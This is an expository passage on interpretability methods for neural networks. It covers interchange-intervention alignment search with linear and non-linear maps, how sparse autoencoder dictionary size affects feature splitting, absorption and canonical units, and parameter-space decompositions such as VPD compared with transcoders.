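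In the addition example, we could map the mixture of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 1) to a state that leads to 8, and conclude that the site holds *a* + *b*. We could equally map it to a state that leads to 3, and conclude that the site holds *b* + *c*. Both maps would have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, because we do all the addition when we construct the map, and the network only has to be able to output 8 and 3.

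### Learning the maps in practice

The theorem says that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on real networks:

| Kind of map | What it assumes about variables |
|---|---|
| Identity | Each has its own neurons |
| Linear (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) | Each has its own directions |
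| Reversible neural network | Each has some reversible encoding, which may be non-linear |

The first experiment used a version of the task with two pairs of objects and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which would suggest that the variables are mainly in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

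The maps failed on one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and does all the comparing in the last step. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it couldn't get past 55% even on its training examples. A perfect map probably exists, but it seems to be too complicated for a reversible network of that size.

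Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on the task of choosing the right name. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something is the first or the second person mentioned. In the largest model, an eight-layer non-linear map had almost perfect accuracy before training and throughout it, although the model only starts to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Non-linear maps also matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, so these results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

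The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithms were known. Two natural algorithms can check whether X and Y are both true or Y and Z are both true. One computes "X and Y" and "Y and Z", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "X or Z", then checks whether Y is also true. They always give the same output, like the two analyses of exclusive-or. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then tested each network for both. The figures are for the second layer, where training had put the variables.

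| Network's real algorithm | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X and Y", "Y and Z" | About 100% | About 75% | Almost 100% |
| "X or Z", Y | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, but the non-linear maps couldn't distinguish the two algorithms. The researchers had chosen which algorithm each network would use, so a perfect score for the other algorithm is a false positive if the aim is to find out how the network does the task.

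### Implementation and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise this as a new version of an old problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also respect the system's parts and the causal relations among them. The theorem shows that Chalmers's requirement doesn't solve the problem when the mapping is unrestricted.

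They are inclined to accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map matches to it, rather than limit which maps are allowed. They reason that even a contrived map gives someone who has it control over the network, since it specifies what to change to get each result the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm is a good explanation.

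Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the difference with a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches, then separately computes the final answer from all four objects and outputs it. No part of it checks the second pair alone. But the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two results agree, so we can treat "the results agree" as the missing variable, and the obvious algorithm then describes the circuit. However, to intervene and set "first pair matches" to yes, we have to fix the first result and also rewire the second so that it depends only on the last two objects. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the obvious algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about which explanations are good.

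They argue that we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, as well as explain the behaviour we have already observed. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces, and we think this is because she represents whether two things are the same. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to manage the task with arrows. If she then fails the task, whatever we found inside her didn't represent sameness in general. A contrived map doesn't support such predictions, because it bears no relation to how the system handles inputs that the map wasn't built for. On this view, a map is useful for explanation to the extent that it helps us predict behaviour in new cases.

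One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this. In their main tests of the name task, the sentences used to train and test the map could share names. When they tested with different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to an untrained model. In the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100%, and linear ones did fairly well. Unlike the original test, the test with new names distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

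Geiger, Harding and Icard are less convincing when they suggest that contrived maps pose little threat because even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but maps of the same kind were successfully trained to match untrained language models and to match networks to the wrong algorithm. Those maps also passed on new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs. An ordinary split between training and test data is therefore not enough, and the test inputs have to differ in a way that matters to the algorithm, as the new names did.

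### For and against linear maps

Most researchers use linear maps. Most layers in a network begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. Linear maps also have less freedom to solve the task themselves. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map was near perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues feel that this favours linear maps, but admit they can't justify the feeling formally.

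Researchers have also successfully used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and factual recall. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite an experiment in which variables located by linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. But finding so many linear variables is weak evidence that networks store most variables linearly, because a search with linear maps can't find any other kind. Successful predictions are better evidence because they could have been wrong.

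Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence are a clear exception. They can store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the vector. The vectors for different positions form nested layers, like an onion's, and no rotation gives each position its own coordinates. Other studies report non-linear encodings of grammatical structure in language models. The circle for the days of the week and a similar helix for numbers are less clear exceptions, because a linear map can pick out the few dimensions that contain the whole shape. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, but this may partly be because few people have looked for one with other methods.

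Linear maps don't remove all ambiguity either. An early layer of the addition network might have one neuron for each of *a*, *b* and *c*, before the network has added anything. For the base, the activations would be (1, 2, 3). Swapping the reading along the direction of *a* + *b* changes them to (2, 3, 3) and the output to 8. Swapping along *b* + *c* changes them to (1, 0.5, 1.5) and the output to 3. Both hypotheses make perfect predictions at this layer, for any base and source, although the network has computed neither sum. To find out which sum it computes first, we would have to look at a later layer, where *a* and *b* are no longer available separately. Linear maps can also score above chance on random networks, and Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction in GPT-2 small came from a linear search.

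### What a successful match can establish

Given the theorem, finding some map with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy does little to show that a network implements an algorithm. The claim has to specify which kinds of map the researcher allowed. The theorem has little effect on studies that fix the map in advance. Wang and colleagues, for instance, patched the outputs of four attention heads without training anything to produce the effect they predicted. If a thorough linear search fails to find *b* + *c* at a site, that still counts against a linear encoding there.

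For learned maps, comparisons are more trustworthy than single scores. The evidence for an algorithm is good if a simple map matches it to the trained network, the same kind of map does worse with a rival algorithm or a random network, and the match still holds for new kinds of input. These tests do not single out one grain, because the odd-and-even algorithm and the algorithm with exact sums are both true of the network and would both pass.

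As with the adders in the microprocessor, somebody has to propose an algorithm before alignment search can test it. People can do this for addition or for choosing between two names, but nobody has an algorithm for most of what a large language model does.

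## Dictionary size and the grain of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions. Researchers look at which texts activate each direction to work out what it represents. Unlike alignment search, this method doesn't require them to propose the parts in advance, but they must still choose how many directions the SAE learns in total.

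### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes how active each latent in the dictionary is:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

The decoder has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the activation of its latent and adds up the results to get a reconstruction of *x*:

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*.

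Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions for Korean text, HTTP requests and citations from the earlier example, with *b* and *c* equal to zero. For Korean text alone, the latents' activations are 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (1, 0), which is a perfect reconstruction. For Korean text with an HTTP request, *x* is (0.5, 0.87), and the Korean and HTTP latents each have an activation of 0.5. The decoder then returns (0.25, 0.43), which is only half the length of *x*.

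Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, where *S* is often the sum of the latents' activations and λ is its weight. TopK designs have no penalty and instead keep only the *k* most active latents for each input.

The SAE's loss does not measure what the network does with its activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that this makes a latent's effects on the output useful as an independent check. This limit on the loss also means that an SAE selects parts by how concisely they describe the activations, so it could select a part that has no function in Cummins's sense.

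Researchers set the grain by choosing the number of latents, called the dictionary size, before training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on one layer of 512 neurons.

### How one latent becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of ordinary characters. In the dictionary with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent that was active throughout base64 strings. In the dictionary with 4,096, three latents covered the same strings. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded to base64 that encodes readable text, which the researchers worked out after noticing that it was active on a token that decodes to six spaces. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

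The finer latents also differ in their effects. The smallest dictionary has a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which raises the scores of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which raises those of "quotient" and "subgroup". An account of how the model predicts nouns could use either grain. However, the finer latents aren't always subdivisions of the coarser ones, because latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

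Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would contain an idealised set of features. The network would store similar features in nearly the same direction, and a small dictionary would have one latent for each cluster of similar features. If so, choosing the correct size would matter less than it seems, because a small dictionary would be a summary of a large one.

### How a latent acquires exceptions

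A summary should be less detailed than the original but still true. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a failure to meet this standard, called feature absorption. Some latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter were inactive for certain words with the right letter. For those words, a different latent carried the information about the letter and affected the output instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose a network represents "begins with L" by the direction (1, 0) and "London" by (0, 1), so that the word "London" produces (1, 1). An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs this with two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Now suppose the London latent points along (1, 1)/√2. It can reconstruct (1, 1) by itself with an activation of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ if the other latent stays off. Training therefore favours a latent for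 "begins with L, except in London". A researcher who saw that latent respond to "lemon", "ladder" and "Lisbon" would probably label it "begins with L".

*A is for Absorption* tested Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. None of the SAEs detected first letters as well as a simple linear classifier trained on the same activations. Adjusting the SAEs' settings reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it.

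Larger dictionaries also seem to have less reliable latents. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. On average, 92% to 94% did for Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, and 85% to 87% for those with about a million. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to be indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. Tian et al. had to exclude latents that were rare or needed a long context, which removed 51% of the latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the averages cover rather different selections of latents. Absorption could cause this decline, but the experiment doesn't show that it did.

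### Canonical units and stitching

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether any dictionary size gives the right parts. They defined canonical units as a set that is unique (no alternative version exists), complete (it includes every feature needed) and atomic (no unit in it divides into smaller ones).

They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and doubled the dictionary size each time. Five of them are listed here.

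| Dictionary size | Average number of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error falls with every doubling, by a little less each time, and never levels off at a size that one could call correct.

A larger dictionary might reduce the error by describing the same features more precisely or by including features that the smaller one lacks. To find out, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary to another, a method they call SAE stitching:

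1. Compare the direction of a latent in the larger dictionary with every direction in the smaller one, and note the highest cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones).
2. If the highest similarity is below 0.7, classify the latent as novel and add it to the smaller dictionary.
3. If it is above 0.7, classify it as a reconstruction latent, and swap it for the similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

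The similarity threshold was set at 0.7 because adding a latent below it usually reduced the error, while adding one above it usually increased the error by making the dictionary represent the same thing twice. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries the best threshold was 0.4, so the number of latents that count as novel depends partly on a rule of thumb.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. Adding these novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When the phrase appeared, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete as well as coarse. By adding novel latents and swapping the others, the researchers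 could move in stages from 768 latents to 12,288.

Much larger dictionaries are incomplete too. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

Dictionaries of the same size can still differ. When Leask and colleagues compared same-size GPT-2 dictionaries, the results were fairly stable, with close matches for 94% of the latents. The training text also affects which latents an SAE learns. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on a model's ordinary training text generally lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one.

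### Six latents or nine

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which splitting wouldn't explain. Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger dictionary had combined simpler features, and illustrated the idea with colours and shapes.

Suppose a network represents whether an object is red, green or blue and whether it is a circle, a square or a triangle. Each of these six values has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others, and a blue square is represented as the sum of the blue and square directions. A dictionary with six latents, one for each value, reconstructs a blue square with two activations of 1. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, reconstructs it with one activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is just the sparsity penalty, which is 2λ with six latents and 1.41λ with nine.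 The nine-latent dictionary therefore has the lower loss for any λ above zero, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

The same calculation works for ten colours and ten shapes.

| Values | Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | Separate | 6 | 2 | 2λ |
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | Combined | 9 | 1 | 1.41λ |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes | Separate | 20 | 2 | 2λ |
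| 10 colours, 10 shapes | Combined | 100 | 1 | 1.41λ |

The saving for each input is the same as before, but it now takes 80 extra latents instead of three. The loss has no penalty for extra latents, so combinations lower it whenever the dictionary has room for them. With 60 latents, an SAE could keep the 20 separate ones and add 40 of the 100 combinations. If all combinations are equally common, the average number of active latents drops from 2 to 1.6. Absorption then occurs again, because the "blue" latent has to stay off for every blue shape that has its own latent.

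Suppose the network's task is to name the colour. With 20 latents, one detects blue and raises the score of "blue". With 100 latents, ten do this, and a researcher might mistake a single step for ten. But some combinations may be real units. If the network treated blue squares differently from all other blue things and all other squares, a latent for blue squares would be appropriate. The SAE's loss can't distinguish the two cases because it ignores what later layers do.

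In this example the error would stop falling at about 20 latents, a good clue to the right size. The GPT-2 dictionaries gave no such clue. The example also casts doubt on the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features. As long as activating fewer latents reduces the loss, training an unlimited dictionary favours ever longer combinations. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the limit is one latent for every data point.

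### Taking "Einstein" apart

If latents in large dictionaries are combinations, it should be possible to divide them into parts. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They used it to rewrite each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary as a sum of about four meta-latents, drawn from a set of 2,304.

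The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test these results, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the test was easy because the other four candidates were random and so usually unrelated to the descriptions.

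The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of ordinary SAEs with dictionaries of about the same size. Replacing the meta-latents with these SAE latents made the reconstructions only slightly worse. A larger dictionary is therefore finer in that it has more parts, but those parts aren't necessarily more basic. The smaller dictionary may contain the simpler ones.

The evidence that large dictionaries aren't atomic is good but incomplete. The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that isn't in the sum of its meta-latents. Describing a direction as "scientist" plus "German" doesn't show that the network uses those pieces separately, and an intervention would be needed to show that. The meta-latents might also be combinations, because the meta-SAE is likewise trained to use few of them. Leask and colleagues don't claim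 to have found canonical units, and they are unsure whether any exist.

### Nested dictionaries

In 2025 Bart Bussmann and others tried to change the incentive with Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest group of latents has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and so does each larger group, which includes the smaller ones.

In the example with ten colours and ten shapes, the smallest group might have 20 latents. That group can reconstruct every object only if "blue" is active for all blue objects, including blue squares, so absorption increases the loss. The remaining latents can still represent combinations. The design provides coarse and fine latents together, but someone still has to choose the group sizes.

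In tests, nesting seems to help less than hoped. Tian and colleagues compared seven kinds of SAE, and latents became less reliable as the dictionary grew in all of them, including the Matryoshka design. *Tree SAE* (2026) also aims to learn a hierarchy of latents. It measures absorption by how often the latents that best detect a first letter miss it, splitting by whether adding another latent clearly improves detection, and combined latents by the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. The tests for absorption and splitting require a property that researchers can label in advance, so they can't measure how common these problems are among features nobody has thought of.

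### Dictionaries with random directions

An SAE may fail to recover the true features even with the right number of latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity, then checked how many of the true directions each recovered.

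| Design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each latent an activation threshold. TopK's result shows that an SAE can find the true parts in favourable conditions. But the designs that failed still accounted for about 70% of the variation in the activations, so reconstruction quality didn't reveal the failure. When some features were more common than others, all four designs recovered mainly the most common ones.

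The true directions in a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. They used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Some SAEs had fixed random decoder directions, and some had a random encoder. In a milder version, the decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In the table, causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as Paris's country, without altering others. The two columns come from different SAE designs.

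| SAE | Share of variation explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The mild version also scored almost as high on how well a language model could describe what activates a latent (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well a single latent could detect a concept such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72).

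These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than the phrase "random baseline" suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore still teach the direction a lot. The SAEs with completely fixed parts did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

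Their criticism matters for the choice of grain. An SAE with completely random decoder directions could match a fully trained one at detecting a concept with a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A plausible latent found in a very large dictionary is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

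### Are the most active latents single units?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total activation, with the rest in more than 600 SAEs. A language model read a description of a latent and ranked three texts by how strongly they would activate it. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, but it appeared in about two thirds of the SAEs. It suggests that dominant latents, which researchers would cite most often, are slightly less likely to represent one thing.

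Dominant latents were also more likely to duplicate each other. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for a small Pythia model, one active for "the" and the other mainly for possessives such as "whose". They were active together only 7 times, although one was active 316 times and the other 57. Yet their decoder directions were similar (0.74), and adding either one to the model's activations raised the score of the same word by about the same amount.

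The two latents activate on different inputs but have nearly the same effect on the output, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. This complicates counting a network's parts by counting latents, because a functional analysis could reasonably treat the pair as one part.

### Using more than one dictionary

Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem. Bricken and colleagues suggest starting with a small dictionary to see the main categories of a model's behaviour, then using a larger one to examine the details. They made their discovery about base64 this way, and nobody had predicted that the model would treat encoded text differently. They also found similar latents in separately trained networks, so these latents are unlikely to be products of a single training run. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match was 0.72,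 compared to 0.46 for neurons, across two small transformers that differed only in their random starting points.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. They tested how well a single latent could detect properties such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, and found that the effect of dictionary size varied by property. One latent is better than three for finding all the base64 in a document, but the digit latent, one of the three, is more useful for explaining why the model expects a letter next.

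This defence works well for splitting, because "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be accurate labels, just as three regions and a hundred cell types can both describe the hippocampus. It doesn't work for absorption or for features that a dictionary leaves out. If a latent appears to detect words that begin with L but doesn't activate on "London", its obvious label is wrong rather than coarse. A researcher who uses several dictionaries can choose among grains, but still has to check each latent for exceptions and test what it does in the network.

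## Pieces of the weights as components

An SAE divides a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. Some researchers look for components in the weights instead, because the weights determine how the network gets from one activation to the next and are the only thing training changes. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of vectors of the same dimension, which they call parameter components.

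They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism. The mechanism might involve many neurons in several layers, so no single neuron, head or layer would isolate it, but its contributions to the weights would still form one vector. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs for which the network needs the fact, and on no others.

### Two ways to divide a small matrix

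The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, which consists of two vectors, *v* and *u*. It takes the reading of its input along *v* and outputs *u* multiplied by that reading. In other words, it looks for one direction and writes another. Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces, usually in many ways. Here are two for the same 2-by-2 matrix:

```
     W            A1           A2
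 | 3  1 |     | 2  2 |     |  1 -1 |
 | 1  3 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  | -1  1 |

     W            B1           B2
 | 3  1 |     | 3  0 |     | 0  1 |
 | 1  3 |  =  | 1  0 |  +  | 0  3 |
```

A1, for example, has *v* = (1, 1) and *u* = (2, 2). The table shows what each piece outputs for four inputs.

| Input | W | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
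| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |

If the network only receives inputs like the first two, it needs just one A piece at a time but both B pieces. If it only receives inputs like the last two, it needs fewer B pieces than A pieces at a time. The weights are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which division is better from the weights alone.

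### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require four things of a network's parameter components:

1. They add up to the network's weights.
2. As few of them as possible are necessary for any one input.
3. Any set that includes the necessary ones is enough to produce the network's output for that input.
4. Each is as simple as possible.

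The first requirement ensures that the components are parts of this particular network. It is stricter than circuit faithfulness, which concerns only behaviour. The two exclusive-or networks behave alike on all four inputs, but components that add up to the weights of one don't add up to the weights of the other.

The second makes the components specialised. Without it, we could halve every weight and call the two halves components. It also assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, because otherwise a network would have no separable parts to find.

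The fourth requirement is there because the whole network, taken as a single component, satisfies the other three perfectly.

To see why the third requirement is necessary, suppose that all four inputs in the table occur. We could use A1, A2, B1 and B2, so that each input needs only one of them. These add up to twice W, so we include a fifth component, −W, that no input needs. These five components meet the first two requirements. For the input (1, 1), A1 alone gives the right output, (4, 4). But if we remove only −W, the output is (8, 8), so the third requirement fails.

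The same requirement excludes a lookup table with one component for every text in the training data. Each component could produce the right output for its own text, and one more could make the components add up to the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone could construct this table without looking inside the network.

### From estimates to ablations

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one whose functions were spread over several layers. But each component was as large as the whole network, so memory use grew in proportion to the number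 of components.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) describes a related method that divided a toy network into ten subnetworks, each corresponding strongly to one input feature.

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by using rank-one pieces of single matrices, which they call subcomponents. They also replaced the gradient estimates with ablations. A second network predicts the causal importance of each subcomponent for a given input, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

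mask = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays in full. One with an importance of 0 can be present, absent or anything in between, and the output should still match the original network's. A penalty on *g* favours predicting that as many subcomponents as possible are dispensable. This version also worked on toy networks.

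### Why random ablations are too lenient

Suppose 100 subcomponents are judged unnecessary for some input. Half add 1 to a word's score, and half subtract 1. Their total effect is 0 whether all are present or all are absent. With random masks, the score typically changes by about 3, because most of the effects still cancel. But keeping the 50 that add and removing the 50 that subtract changes the score by 50. Random sampling would almost never produce this combination.

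The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations. It repeatedly adjusts the masks of the unnecessary subcomponents to make the output worse, and trains the decomposition to withstand these adjustments. Wang and colleagues' search for the worst set of heads to remove from their circuit had a similar purpose.

Bushnaq and colleagues show the difference with the sentence "The princess lost her crown". Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched twice for a small set of subcomponents that accounts for this prediction, once testing the set alone and once applying adversarial masks to everything else. The table gives the probability of "her" under three tests.

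| Size of the set | All others removed | Others masked at random | Others masked adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. The six also predict "her" for "The lady lost her crown". They pass an ordinary test of sufficiency and give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. But they don't suppress other pathways that would lead to different words, so they are only a small part of how the model makes its prediction. Even the set of 150 isn't complete, since adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her".

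However, an unrestricted search for bad masks would be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive parts add a little interference to every computation. This interference normally cancels, as in the example with 100 subcomponents, but a search could always select the half of the parts whose interference adds up. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count all of those parts as necessary, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. Accidental interference differs from text to text, while a real fault in the decomposition should recur. They admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

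### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these had some causal importance at each position in a text.

To measure how much of the model this captures, they compared the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) under different masks. They also worked out how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

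| Subcomponents present | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The small differences in loss correspond to large differences in the amount of training, because a model improves very slowly towards the end. Keeping only the supposedly necessary subcomponents gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training.

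Adversarial masks did more damage. The KL divergence between the model's original and masked predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of "unnecessary" subcomponents therefore matter a great deal, and this decomposition meets the third requirement only against a fairly weak search.

### Comparison with transcoders

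A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and study its latents. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP, while each latent of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained both kinds of component on their model, replaced all four MLPs at once, and compared the rise in loss for a given number of active parts. A latent and a subcomponent aren't the same size, so they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP and total weights. VPD gave the smaller rise by all three measures.

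This comparison favours VPD, which is trained to reproduce the final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output. In a second comparison, the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too. Some received the original model's activations as input, and others received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

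| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but did far worse under the others. A transcoder that computed what the MLP computes wouldn't be so sensitive to the change. These transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, and VPD's varied masks discourage that kind of compensation. VPD's advantage is therefore its stability. The claim that it reconstructs the model better with fewer parts holds only for the first comparison.

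### Attention functions spread across heads

Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads as the components of their circuit. VPD divides the matrices that produce queries and keys for all the heads in a layer, so a subcomponent can span several heads, and most do.

A common function of attention is to look at the previous token. In the model's second layer, one head does this most clearly, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, that favours recent tokens in several heads. When they ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect.

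The same head also takes part in other functions. Only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token, and a different pair of subcomponents directs some of the rest to punctuation and line breaks. Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mainly in one head and less strongly in a second. A head can thus be too coarse a unit, because it serves several functions, and also too fine, because each function may need several heads.

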